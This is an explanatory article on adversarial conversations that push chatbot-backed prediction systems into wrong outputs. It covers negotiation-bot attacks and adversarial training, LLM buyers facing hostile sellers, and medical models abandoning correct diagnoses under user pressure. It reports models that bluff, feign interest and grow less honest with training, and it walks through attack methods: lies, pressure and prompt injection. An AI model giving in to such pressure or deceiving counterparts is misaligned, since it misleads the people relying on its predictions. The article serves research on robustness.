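# How a conversation with a chatbot can make the AI system behind it predict wrongly

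## Chatbots, the prediction systems behind them, and the attacker

Many chatbots are the visible part of a system that predicts or decides something about the person using them. For example, customers of Lemonade, an American insurer, file claims by chatting with a bot called AI Jim. According to *Form 10-K*, Lemonade's annual report for 2025 to the US securities regulator, the bot takes 96% of first reports of a loss without a human, and the company processes roughly 55% of claims automatically from start to finish. In an early automated claim described by Claims Journal (2017), a trade publication, a policyholder reported the theft of a $979 parka. Within seconds, the bot checked the claim against the policy, ran 18 anti-fraud algorithms on it, approved it and sent payment instructions to the bank.

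Some of that work is looking up what the policy covers, and some is predicting whether the customer made up the loss. In an early account of the bot, Lemonade wrote that its algorithms tried to estimate how likely this was, and that the company used them only to decide whether to handle a claim automatically or call in a person. Lemonade now also runs a separate application, Forensic Graph, to predict and block fraud, and staff still review many claims before the company pays.

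The chat window in such a system is the front end. The backend turns the conversation into a prediction about a case, such as a diagnosis, a price, a ruling on a refund, or a judgement about whether a caller owns an account. It may be a separate model or the same language model that does the chatting. An adversarial dialogue is a conversation in which a user tries to make the prediction wrong in a way the user wants. A customer who misremembers what a coat cost can cause the same error but is not an attacker.

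### Three ways to connect a chat to a prediction

In some systems, the front end fills in a record from the chat and a separate model reads the record. Engineers call the filling-in step dialogue state tracking. *ASSIST* (2022) defines it as a function that takes the dialogue so far and returns a list of predefined slots, each with a value. For an insurance claim, the slots might be the item, its price and the date of the loss. If the customer types an inflated price, the front end writes it into the price slot, and the scoring model receives the number without the conversation around it.

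Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MoBayes*, built a medical system on this plan. A large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) talks with the patient and converts each answer into a clinical feature, its value, and a weight for how sure the patient sounded. A separate statistical module holds a probability for every candidate disease. It updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks the question likely to be most informative, and gives a diagnosis once one disease passes a set threshold. If no disease has passed it when the questions run out, the module abstains, meaning that it gives no diagnosis because the evidence does not support one. The language model never has access to the probabilities.

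An invented example shows how a lie affects such a module. Suppose diseases A and B are equally likely at the start, and fever occurs in 90% of patients with A and 20% of patients with B. If a patient with a fever reports it, the module raises the probability of A from 50% to about 82%. If the same patient denies the fever, the module lowers the probability to about 11%. It applies Bayes' rule correctly in both cases, but in the second the answer it uses is false. The weight for certainty does not help much, because it discounts answers that sound hesitant, so a flat denial counts for more than a truthful "I think so".

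Other systems use a single language model to ask the questions and give the verdict, and keep no separate record. *C-PATH* (2025) describes one that chats with patients about their symptoms and recommends a hospital department. A false statement becomes part of the conversation history, which contains all earlier messages from both sides and which the system rereads at each turn. The history also includes the user's tone, any claim to expertise, the number of times the user has repeated a point, and the system's own earlier replies. All of this can influence the verdict, because nothing separates the evidence from how the user presented it. To save space in long conversations, C-PATH prunes old turns and can summarise them, and a summary might preserve a false statement while omitting the doubts that surrounded it.

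The third arrangement is the agent, a language model that predicts and then acts through tools, such as a database search or a payment function. The model produces a tool call, the software runs it, and the result is added to the history before the model continues. A false statement in the user's message can affect the details of a tool call, such as the amount of a refund. A search of the order records may contradict the customer before any harm occurs, but when the tool is a payment function, a wrong prediction results in a transfer of money. Real products mix the designs. Lemonade's bot pays claims as an agent would, while Forensic Graph and the bots use a common store of customer data.

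There is little public evidence on separate scoring models behind chatbots. Most studies of adversarial dialogue test a single language model that both holds the conversation and makes the prediction, and companies have little reason to publish how an invented story changes their fraud scores. The available evidence is mostly about the step that fills in the record. Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, found that small changes in wording often made models mislabel users' requests. *Do you follow me?* (2022), a survey of dialogue state tracking, called unusual messages in written dialogue an understudied problem. Both papers predate current language models, which handle odd phrasing far better.

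Newer medical work comes closer to this problem but does not test it. In *ELICITED* (2026), a language model interviews a simulated patient while a fixed, separate reader rates the urgency of the case, but the experiment studies which questions draw out useful facts and does not cover deceit. Kesmen and colleagues report that their system still outperforms language models working alone when the patients are "adversarial". The simulated patients in that test vary in personality, command of the language, memory and mental state, which makes them hard to interview, but they are not set up to seek a particular wrong diagnosis.

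### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the relevant goal an integrity violation, in which the attacker makes a system perform badly at its task and produce the output the attacker wants. It distinguishes this from attacks that take a service down or extract private data.

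They also distinguish it from misuse, the usual aim of a jailbreak, in which input gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Instructions for making a weapon are objectionable whoever asks for them, so a filter can look for them in the output. But a shop's system should produce "Your refund is approved" many times a day, and a filter that inspects only that sentence can't tell whether the facts of the case warrant a refund.

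A white-box attacker has access to the target model's internals, such as its parameters, while a black-box attacker does not. Vassilev and colleagues call the range of attacks in between gray-box, such as those where the attacker knows a model's design but not its parameters. They consider black-box attacks the most practical because these need only the interface that every user has. White-box attacks serve mainly to test a system against the worst case. An insurance customer or someone calling a bank nearly always has only black-box access.

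The customer can only send messages and read the replies. Some replies reveal more about the prediction than others, and the less they reveal, the less information an attacker has for adjusting the next message. A shopping agent immediately shows whether it will grant a refund, so the user learns the prediction and can try to change it. A fraud score normally stays hidden, and the claimant finds out only whether the money arrived.

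### Lying, pressing and injecting instructions

An attacker with nothing but a chat window can still go about it in different ways, and they exploit different weaknesses.

The simplest attack is to lie about the facts. The backend may then reason correctly from a false premise, as in the fever example, so improving its reasoning would not help. It needs another source for the fact. Lemonade, for example, may ask for receipts and sometimes police reports when a customer files a claim, and it asks the customer to record a video explaining the claim. All of these can be faked, but that is harder than typing a false sentence.

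Pressing targets the system's judgement without changing the facts it has. The user disagrees, insists, appeals to authority or asks whether the system is sure, and the system changes its answer. Pressing exploits sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Sycophancy comes partly from training. Developers commonly train a preference model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. *PARROT* (2025) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, which found that such preference models score answers higher for matching the user's beliefs. Training on those scores therefore rewards the chatbot for agreeing.

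Changing one's mind is often correct, so a definition of sycophancy has to allow for it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a stated belief or an objection; the model shifts towards it; and the shift damages the model's grounding in evidence, for instance because the model skips a correction it should have made. A doctor's assistant that revises a diagnosis because the patient objected a third time meets all three conditions, while one that revises it after a new test result meets at most the first two.

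Lying to the model and pressing it can overlap. Li and colleagues count a user's claim to be an expert as a cue, and they allow for cues that the user frames as facts. Suppose a patient falsely says she is a nurse and disputes the diagnosis. Her lie isn't about her symptoms, and if it works, it works by making the model more deferential. A useful test is whether a careful person reading the same conversation would also have been fooled. If so, the problem is the missing verification, and if not, it is the model's judgement.

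In prompt injection, the model follows text as an instruction when it should only assess it. Vassilev and colleagues trace this weakness to the fact that language models receive the developer's instructions and the user's data as a single run of text. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes part of what a visitor typed into a form. The injection is direct when the system's user supplies the text. It is indirect when a third party plants the text in a web page or document that the system will later read, and the user is then often the victim. Adversarial dialogue as defined above involves the direct kind, since the attacker is the person in the chat.

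How well each method works depends on how the system is arranged. Lies get through every arrangement unless something checks the facts. Pressing the system to change its verdict is more likely to work where one model both chats and judges than where a separate module computes the verdict from a record, because an objection to the verdict doesn't fit any slot in the record. An injected instruction might still make the front end of a system like MoBayes record the wrong value, but the front end can only choose from a fixed list and can't write the diagnosis itself. These are inferences from the designs, and few published attacks have tested them. They suggest caution in applying results about sycophancy in a single language model to a bank's or an insurer's scoring system, though results about false facts should carry over more readily.

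### One message or many

The classic problem in adversarial machine learning concerns a fixed input. Let f be the model and y the correct prediction for a case. The attacker chooses an input x once, so that

f(x) ≠ y,

usually with a particular wrong answer in mind. The input might be a photograph with a few altered pixels. Nothing the model outputs can affect x, because x was complete before the model ran. Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*, a study of a negotiation bot, pointed out that this no longer holds in conversation, where each side's input depends on the other side's output.

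Write u₁, u₂ and so on for the user's messages and r₁, r₂ and so on for the replies. The attacker now has a strategy A in place of a single input, and chooses message t after seeing replies 1 to t−1:

uₜ = A(u₁, r₁, …, uₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁).

After n messages, the prediction is a function of the whole history:

f(u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, uₙ).

In a single-prompt attack, the attacker writes one message before seeing any reply. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker sends several messages and can base each one on the system's earlier replies. When n = 1, the formulas for dialogue reduce to the static case. An attacker with several turns can always ignore the replies, so extra turns never reduce the attacker's options. How much they help in practice has to be measured.

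Each reply in these formulas informs the attacker and becomes part of the input to f. The attacker may learn from a refusal which condition the system treats as unmet. If an early reply accepts a doubtful premise, the input includes that acceptance at every later turn. If a separate model does the scoring, the prediction has the form g(R(history)), where R fills in the record and g scores it. The conversation can then change the prediction only by changing the record, however long it runs.

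In some experiments, the messages sent to the model do not depend on its replies. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on extended conversations with language models, separates tests that use a fixed transcript from interactive ones, in which the model's reply changes what comes next. The second experiment in *ELICITED* uses a fixed transcript, since every model rates the same finished triage conversation. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, is interactive. A second language model plays the attacker and writes each message based on the agent's last response, so it can change its approach when the agent refuses or asks for authorisation. A test that replays prepared messages can miss this adaptation even if it has many turns.

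Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the wrong outcome they wanted. An attempt is normally one conversation, and the attacker may be able to start another. If each conversation had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who held 20 would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At the same 5% rate, the risk is much smaller if the system locks an account after one failed attempt.

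## A negotiation bot led into bad deals

In 2019, Cheng and colleagues built programs that haggled with a negotiation bot and tried to talk it into bad deals. They said that, to their knowledge, this was the first work to build adversarial agents, which are programs that play the attacker's side of a conversation, for an interactive dialogue system. Earlier studies had used adversarial examples, which are fixed inputs altered to mislead a model.

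The bot was a small recurrent neural network, far weaker than any current chatbot. The experiment is still useful because one part of the bot wrote messages and another made decisions, so we can see where an error arose, and because the game's scoring shows how many points each wrong decision lost.

### The game and the bot

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues designed both at Facebook's AI laboratory and described them in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and chat to agree on how to divide it. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 across the pool, and the researchers chose the values so that the two players could never both score 10. When one player declares a deal, both separately write down the split they think they agreed on. If the records match, each player scores the value of the items they received;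 otherwise, both score zero. In Cheng and colleagues' version, the talks last at most 10 turns, and players who end them without a deal also score zero.

Lewis and colleagues paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to play the game, and trained their network on the resulting 5,808 dialogues. The front end is a speaking module that writes each message word by word, based on the conversation so far and the values the bot places on the items. The backend is a decision module that reads the whole conversation when the talks end, without first turning it into a list of slots. It estimates how many of each item each side should get, and its prediction is the most probable split that hands out every item exactly once.

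The first version of the bot only imitated people and conceded too easily. The researchers then trained a second version by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to raise the score its actions earn. It practised against a frozen copy of the first version and learned to beat it 7.1 points to 4.2 on average. It lost to people, 4.3 to 5.0, and reached a deal with them in only 67% of games, compared with 90% against the copy. Bots trained or programmed to maximise their points tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked on the frozen copy, but people walked away.

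### An agreement recorded the wrong way round

Cheng and colleagues print a dialogue in which a bot and an attacker negotiate over one book, four hats and one ball. For the bot, the book was worth 2 points, each hat 1 and the ball 4. For the attacker, the values were 1, 1 and 5. The attacker first asked for the hats and two balls, although there was only one ball. The bot replied that it needed the ball and a hat. The attacker then sent a sentence with no subject, which most readers would take as an offer to keep the book and leave the bot everything else.

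On that reading, the bot would get four hats and the ball, worth 8 points out of 10, and it accepted. Its decision module then recorded the opposite split, giving the bot the book and the attacker everything else. The bot scored 2 points and the attacker scored 9.

Accepting 8 points was good bargaining, but the decision module then misjudged who got what because the phrasing was loose. The attacker had found a sentence that the bot's two modules interpreted differently. It had not lied about a fact, pressed the bot to change its mind or slipped in an instruction. A careful person reading the same chat would probably have recorded the split correctly, so better judgement would have prevented the loss without any outside check of the facts.

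### What each attacker knew and gained

Cheng and colleagues measured an attack by its advantage, which is the attacker's average score minus the target's and can range from −10 to 10. They also reported the positive advantage rate, the share of dialogues in which the attacker scored more than the target. An attacker can have a high rate but a low advantage if it wins most dialogues by a little and loses the rest by a lot.

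The black-box attacker saw the bot's messages and, at the end, the split the bot recorded. It learned by playing, with the advantage as its reward, so lowering the bot's score by a point increased its reward as much as raising its own score by a point. The white-box attackers also had access to the weights of both modules. One kind tried to make the bot close the talks at once and record a bad split. Another tried to make the bot lower its demands in its next reply, after which the attacker closed the talks itself. The strongest attacker could do either, and negotiated normally until one of the two attacks looked likely to work.

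These are the results over 2,000 random scenarios against the version of the bot trained by reinforcement learning:

| Opponent | Opponent's score | Bot's score | Advantage | Positive advantage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy of the bot, no attack | 5.05 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 44.7% |
| Attacker reusing sentences from other dialogues | 5.65 | 6.84 | −1.19 | 36.1% |
| Black-box attacker trained by playing | 7.11 | 4.79 | 2.32 | 69.4% |
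| White-box, bot lowers its demands first | 6.78 | 6.01 | 0.77 | 69.2% |
| White-box, bot closes at once | 8.72 | 3.77 | 4.95 | 90.2% |
| White-box, combined and choosing its moment | 8.73 | 2.95 | 5.78 | 86.9% |

The paper's abstract lists the bot's advantage as 2.68 before the attacks and −5.76 after them, but 2.68 is the bot's lead over the weaker version that only imitated people. The fair baseline for the attacks in the table is 0.05.

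Access to the weights more than doubled what the attacker gained, though it helped much less when the bot had to send another message before the decision. The attacker's sentence then had to produce a particular reply that would lead to a bad split, instead of leading to one directly. In one dialogue where the bot ended the talks at once, it recorded a split worth zero to itself and 10 to the attacker, so it would have done no worse by refusing to deal.

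The number of ordinary turns before the attack made little difference. Cheng and colleagues repeated the attack that makes the bot close at once after one, two, three and four ordinary turns, and the advantage stayed between 4.84 and 5.52, with the highest value after one turn. They attribute the strongest attacker's success to its freedom to choose when to attack. Its advantage was 0.83 points higher than when attacking after two turns, the setting used in their main comparison, but only 0.26 points higher than when attacking after one.

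### Why reused sentences failed

Cheng and colleagues tested whether some sentences would confuse the bot in any dialogue, so that an attacker could collect and reuse them. Their attacker negotiated normally for three turns and then, if the talks were still open, sent a sentence that had worked well for the trained attacker in another dialogue. It finished 1.19 points behind the bot, a worse result than ordinary negotiation without an attack.

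They attribute the failure to differences between dialogues in item values and conversation history. Whether a closing sentence that trades away the book works depends on whether there is a book, what it is worth to each side, and what the bot has just demanded. The decision module processes all of this together, so the same last message can produce a good split in one conversation and a bad one in another. The successful attacks could not have been stopped with a list of forbidden sentences or run from a script. The bot's replies were useful because the attacker could learn from them what its next message had to fit, and one or two replies were enough. However, this test covered only one way of reusing sentences, on one small network.

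### The rule that guaranteed agreement

The attackers had an advantage over players in the original game because they did not have to write down a split. Each attacker automatically received the items the bot did not record for itself, so the two sides agreed in 100% of dialogues. The unattacked pair had to produce matching records and did so in only 76% of games. Both sides scored zero in the other 24%.

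This makes the raw scores in the table misleading. Under the black-box attack, the bot's average falls only from 5.00 to 4.79, but the 5.00 includes zeros from failed games. When the unattacked pair reached a deal, the bot averaged about 6.5 points (5.00 divided by 0.764), so the attack lowered its score by about 1.8 points per deal.

The rule also raises the attackers' advantage. In the example with the book, the hats and the ball, if the attacker had recorded the natural reading of its own offer, the two records would have conflicted and both sides would have scored zero. If the attackers had failed to agree as often as the unattacked pair, with the failures spread evenly over all dialogues, the advantages would have fallen from 2.32 and 5.78 to about 1.8 and 4.4. They might have fallen further, because an attack that works by making the bot misread the deal is the kind most likely to end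 in conflicting records. But a white-box attacker could work out what the bot was about to record and record the same thing.

Cheng and colleagues chose the rule to test the bot's robustness, and it is defensible for that purpose. It also resembles many real systems better than the original game does. When a shop's system records that a refund is due, the customer receives it without having to submit a matching record. The original rule would be a better model of a negotiation between two firms that both sign a contract, and in that case the measured advantages are probably too high.

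### Training the bot against its attacker

The usual protection against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the developer adds the altered inputs to the training data with the correct answers attached. A dialogue offers no fixed inputs to add, so Cheng and colleagues trained the bot against the attacker itself. Write θ for the bot's weights, φ for the attacker's, and A(θ, φ) for the attacker's average advantage. The aim is

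min_θ max_φ A(θ, φ).

The inner part finds the attacker that does best against a given bot, and the outer part finds the bot against which that attacker gains least. Nobody can solve this exactly for neural networks, so the researchers alternated between updating the bot by reinforcement learning and updating the attacker to counter the changed bot. They kept updating the attacker because a model trained on the output of one fixed attack tends to learn little beyond that attack's peculiarities.

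The black-box attacker's advantage fell from 2.32 to −1.80. It still outscored the bot in 63% of dialogues, so it must have lost heavily in the rest. The strongest white-box attacker, which had played no part in the training, fell from 5.78 to 3.98, and the white-box attack that made the bot close at once barely weakened, from 4.95 to 4.52. The bot had improved mostly against the kind of opponent it had practised against, and an attacker with access to the weights could still find sentences that worked. Ordinary play did not suffer, and agreement with an opponent that wasn't attacking rose from 76% to 92%.

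*RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) applied the same idea to two small language models. One plays a bank's support agent, which has to pick the right one of six tools, such as filing a dispute or passing the customer to a person. The other plays a customer, whose reward rises when the agent picks wrongly. After each match, one of the two retrains, mostly on conversations it lost, while the other stays frozen. On 12 test scenarios, the agent's choice of tool improved from 75% correct to 100%, and the share of conversations that met every requirement rose from 25% to 50%. Outright failures stayed at 33%, but they now came from skipped procedures and poor conversation. The customer also improved, so the agent's win rate against it fell each time the customer had retrained, and went from 59% at the start to 62% at the end, a difference well within the noise.

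A bot that practises against a single frozen opponent can do worse against others, as the Facebook bot did when it met human players. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, found the same problem in the same game with current language models. Their larger models, each trained against one fixed partner, reached a deal with that partner in 86% to 90% of games, but in only 46% to 56% when they played a copy of themselves. The results varied by opponent, and one of these models reached a deal in 88% of games against GLM-5.2, which it had never met. When the researchers trained both sides together, with a separate reward for each, the agents reached deals with outside models in 93% to 98% of games. None of these opponents was trying to exploit the agent, so the figures measure only how well bargaining skill carries over to unfamiliar opponents. They still give a developer a reason to test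 a hardened bot against attackers it has not practised with.

### Language-model buyers facing difficult sellers

Companies now use language models in real negotiations. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. Some newer test environments don't require the system to infer from the chat what the parties agreed, which is the step where the Facebook bot went wrong. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), for example, ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models and kept binding offers separate from the chat. In that setup, an opponent can do damage only by influencing which offers a model makes or accepts.

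Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested that influence. In each of up to six rounds, a buyer and a seller, both language models, exchange a message and a formal action such as an offer at a stated price. The buyer has a secret budget B and the seller a secret cost C. If they settle on a price P, the buyer's reward is

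R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

The buyer scores 0.79 points for buying a bottle of cologne at $30 when the budget is $56 and the cost is $23.24. Paying $56 scores zero, as does walking away. An offer above the budget ends the talks and loses the buyer one point.

The researchers then added a paragraph to the seller's instructions, telling it to beg, insult the buyer, or refuse almost every offer. They tried each version on 128 products. The buyers included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting and Qwen3-30B, a much smaller open model tested before and after reinforcement learning on this reward.

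| Buyer and measure | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reward | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.227 | 0.026 |
| GPT-5.4, deals reached | 91.8% | 89.3% | 63.7% | 6.6% |
| Untrained Qwen, reward | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |
| Untrained Qwen, offers over budget | 10.4% | 7.8% | 19.0% | 36.7% |
| Trained Qwen, reward | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| Trained Qwen, deals reached | 92.0% | 76.6% | 73.2% | 40.0% |

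The figures for the three difficult sellers come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives lower rewards for GPT-5.4 (0.126 against the insulting seller and −0.001 against the unyielding one) and does not explain the difference.

Begging hardly worked on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 captured 0.402 of the available savings from the neutral seller and 0.380 from the begging one, a difference about the size of the measurement error. Liu and colleagues attribute the limited savings of such models to "artificial empathy", but GPT-5.4's savings were already low with the neutral seller. Begging reduced the trained buyer's savings more, mainly because that buyer closed fewer deals.

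Insults had a clearer effect. In the appendix figures, dividing GPT-5.4's reward by its deal rate shows that it captured about 44% of the available savings per completed deal with the neutral seller and about 36% with the insulting one. By these figures, it paid the insulting seller somewhat higher prices, but most of the lost reward came from talks that ended without a deal. If the main text's figure of 0.126 is the correct one, the effect on prices was much larger.

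GPT-5.4 reached almost no deals with the unyielding seller, which had instructions to refuse nearly everything. It never offered more than its budget, and its reward was close to zero, which is what a sensible buyer would earn by leaving. Liu and colleagues describe the untrained models as collapsing under pressure, which is too strong for this case. The untrained Qwen model is a better example of bad decisions under pressure. It offered more than its budget in 37% of talks with the unyielding seller, compared with 10% with the neutral one, although it had instructions to quit instead. Training cut this to about 1%.

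The trained buyer also learned to bluff without being programmed to. In the cologne negotiation, it told the seller that it could pay no more than $30, although its budget was $26 higher. Lewis and colleagues had seen a similar unprogrammed tactic in 2017, when their bots feigned interest in worthless items so that they could later give them up as a concession.

Unlike Cheng and colleagues' attackers, a seller with a fixed instruction to be rude isn't looking for the buyer's weak points, so these rewards are weak evidence of the worst that a determined opponent could do. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that current models resist obvious exploitation of contracts, and called for more study of attacks that adapt. One likely weak point is the opening offer. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that language models accurately work out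 what the other side wants when given the information, but their deals depend heavily on the opening offers and less on what the items are worth to each side.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the better-informed models were systematically dishonest and their opponents mildly credulous, but lying did not lead to better deals. When the researchers trained a small model on its bargaining results, it negotiated better but became less honest. Training the buyer and seller together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller, and the two sides gained less in total than the untrained models had.

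## Medical diagnoses changed by a user's suggestions

A medical exam question has a known answer, so researchers can see the turn at which a model gives up a correct diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues could only count the points their bot lost, because a negotiation has no correct price. Several teams ran experiments with medical questions in 2026. In most of them, the user only suggests a different disease, without reporting a new symptom or test result.

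### One wrong alternative per turn

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, turned multiple-choice questions into conversations. Each conversation in their "stick-or-switch" design starts with a medical case and two options, the correct diagnosis and a wrong one. If the model picks the correct one, the user offers another wrong option from the same question and asks whether the model will stick to its answer or switch. The conversation ends when the model switches or the wrong options run out. The user gives no reasons, claims no expertise and never says the model is mistaken.

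In a second version, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis, so the right answer was "None of the above", which they treat as an abstention. The model had to keep this answer while the user suggested one wrong disease after another. A third version had only two turns. The model first abstained when shown a wrong disease, and the user then suggested either the correct diagnosis or a second wrong one.

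The researchers tested 17 models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam; MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams; and the JAMA Clinical Challenges, which are difficult real cases from journals of the American Medical Association. Each open-weight model answered 1,200 questions from each set, and each OpenAI model answered 400.

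### How a small risk per turn adds up

To measure how long an answer lasts, Guo and colleagues use a survival rate. For n questions, let ŷᵢₜ be the model's choice on question i at turn t, and yᵢ the answer it should keep. The survival rate through turn T is

C_T = (1/n) Σᵢ Πₜ 1[ŷᵢₜ = yᵢ],

where t runs from 1 to T and the bracket equals 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because the formula multiplies the brackets, a single wrong choice sets a question to zero for all later turns. C_T is therefore the share of questions on which the right answer has held at every turn so far.

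Suppose a model has a 0.92 probability of keeping the right answer at each turn, and the turns are independent. Then C_T, the probability that it keeps the right answer through all T turns, is 0.92^T, which is 0.92 after one turn, 0.85 after two, 0.78 after three and 0.72 after four. Although the model seems dependable at each turn, it loses more than a quarter of its right answers within four turns.

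Turns in a real conversation are unlikely to be independent, partly because the model changes its answer more readily on some questions than on others. If it never changes its answer on half of the questions and keeps each of its other answers with probability 0.84 per turn, it still keeps an average of 92% of its answers in the first turn, but only about 75% through four turns. If it changes its answer on 8% of the questions in the first turn and never on the rest, it keeps 92% however long the user continues.

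*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials on medical questions with five open-weight models, and found that both questions and models differed in how vulnerable they were. When a user challenged an earlier answer, the odds of a false claim succeeding were about 16 times as high for a question one standard deviation more vulnerable than average, and 5.6 times as high for a model one standard deviation more vulnerable. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients insisted on a belief for three turns, and most changes of diagnosis came the first time the patient insisted. Both results suggest that the share of conversations in which the model keeps its original answer often falls early and then levels off.

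Escalating pressure can have the opposite effect. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) put three rounds of it on nine models that had first answered correctly. When a user posing as the chief of medicine pressured GPT-4o, the share of correct diagnoses that had turned wrong averaged about 45% over the first two rounds and reached 96% by the third. If the risk per round had been constant and produced the same final share, that average would have been about 78%, so the model became more likely to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one as the pressure grew.

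### The "conversation tax"

Guo and colleagues compared each model's survival rate at the end of the conversation with its accuracy when it saw all the options in one message. They call the loss the "conversation tax". These are some of their results on MedQA:

| Model | Accuracy, all options at once | Correct diagnosis kept to the end | Correct abstention kept to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 69.5% |
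| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4% | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.8% | 34.1% | 52.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Average of all 17 | 57.4% | 41.0% | 25.0% |

Average accuracy fell by 16.4 points because the models had to choose repeatedly. Each choice was easier than the original question, since all the models did better when choosing between only two options.

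Three models, Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, account for more than half of the average loss. Without them, the average loss would be about 7.5 points. They ended at about 6% on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets. A model that chose at random between two options at each turn would keep 6.25% of its answers through four turns and 12.5% through three. The three models' choices may therefore have been close to random, perhaps because they misinterpreted the format of the question. Their results are weak evidence of how far a suggestion can sway a model that understands the question.

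Correct abstention fell by 32.4 points, to 25.0%. The baseline is doubtful, because the paper's appendix lists the same starting percentages for abstention as for accuracy, for every model and question set. The drop therefore seems to compare the abstentions that the models maintained with the diagnoses they got right when they saw all the options together. However, the final rate does not depend on the baseline, and was similarly low on MedMCQA (22.7%) and the JAMA cases (19.8%).

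GPT-5.2 lost less than one point of accuracy on MedQA, but by the end it had kept the correct abstention ("None of the above") on only 69.5% of the questions. On the JAMA cases, its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 76.2%, and it kept the abstention on 49.0%. One plausible reason for the larger drop in abstentions is that a model that has chosen a diagnosis can compare each new disease with it, while a model that has abstained has no diagnosis to compare with a suggestion that fits some of the symptoms.

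Larger models usually had more medical knowledge, but their accuracy did not reliably hold up better in conversation. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters lost 17.2 points of accuracy on MedQA, ten times as much as Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. The only models that sometimes did better in the conversation than with a single message had fewer than 5 billion parameters. The smaller of the two Llama models in the table did better on abstention than the larger one. Xiao and colleagues also found that larger models were not consistently better, and in their tests Qwen3-4B was much better at keeping its diagnoses than Qwen3-30B.

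### What happens after an abstention

A model that abstains should still accept the correct diagnosis if the user suggests it. On average, the models accepted 65.7% of the right suggestions on MedQA and 36.3% of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but accepted far too many wrong ones. Guo and colleagues report that many models switch blindly, giving up their abstention at nearly the same rate for right and wrong suggestions. This fits the three weak Qwen 3 models, which accepted 47% to 49% of both kinds on MedQA, and the two smallest models, with 1 billion parameters each, but it is too strong for the group as a whole.

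GPT-5.2 was much more selective, accepting 93.1% of the right suggestions and 4.2% of the wrong ones on MedQA. Both models accepted wrong suggestions more often on the harder JAMA cases than on MedQA. The rate rose from 4.2% to 20.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 15.4% to 53.0% for GPT-4o. Both still accepted more than 90% of the right suggestions on the JAMA cases, so a test that used only right suggestions would have missed the change.

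### Who is supposed to hold the opinion

Unlike patients, exam questions supply the correct diagnosis as one of the options. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen et al., 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 cases, with and without answer options. The models received the clinical findings over several turns, in a fixed order, and then had to give a diagnosis. Average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. On one set of skin-disease cases, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 100% with options and 84.8% without.

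The two formats also differed in their instructions and scoring. In the format without answer options, another language model judged whether a diagnosis matched the reference answer. Two resident physicians checked a sample and confirmed only 69% of the matches it had accepted, so the 57.0% figure may be somewhat too high.

After a model had given its own diagnosis, the researchers told it that other people favoured a particular wrong one. In one condition these people were several experienced clinicians who had independently reviewed the case, and in the other they were neighbours with no medical training. The named disease was the same in both. A further set of messages described five clinicians who disagreed, with between one and four of them supporting the correct diagnosis and the rest the wrong one. The models could abstain throughout. The table gives final accuracy for four of them:

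| Opinion presented to the model | GPT-5-mini | MedGemma-27B | Med42-70B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 61.4% | 58.4% | 45.6% |
| Neighbours, all wrong | 72.8% | 61.8% | 58.3% | 43.8% |
| Clinicians, all wrong | 58.7% | 25.0% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| Five clinicians, one right | 64.3% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 44.6% |
| Five clinicians, two right | 72.2% | 53.1% | 64.5% | 44.7% |
| Five clinicians, three right | 82.3% | 74.9% | 75.0% | 47.1% |
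| Five clinicians, four right | 90.1% | 87.3% | 85.4% | 51.4% |

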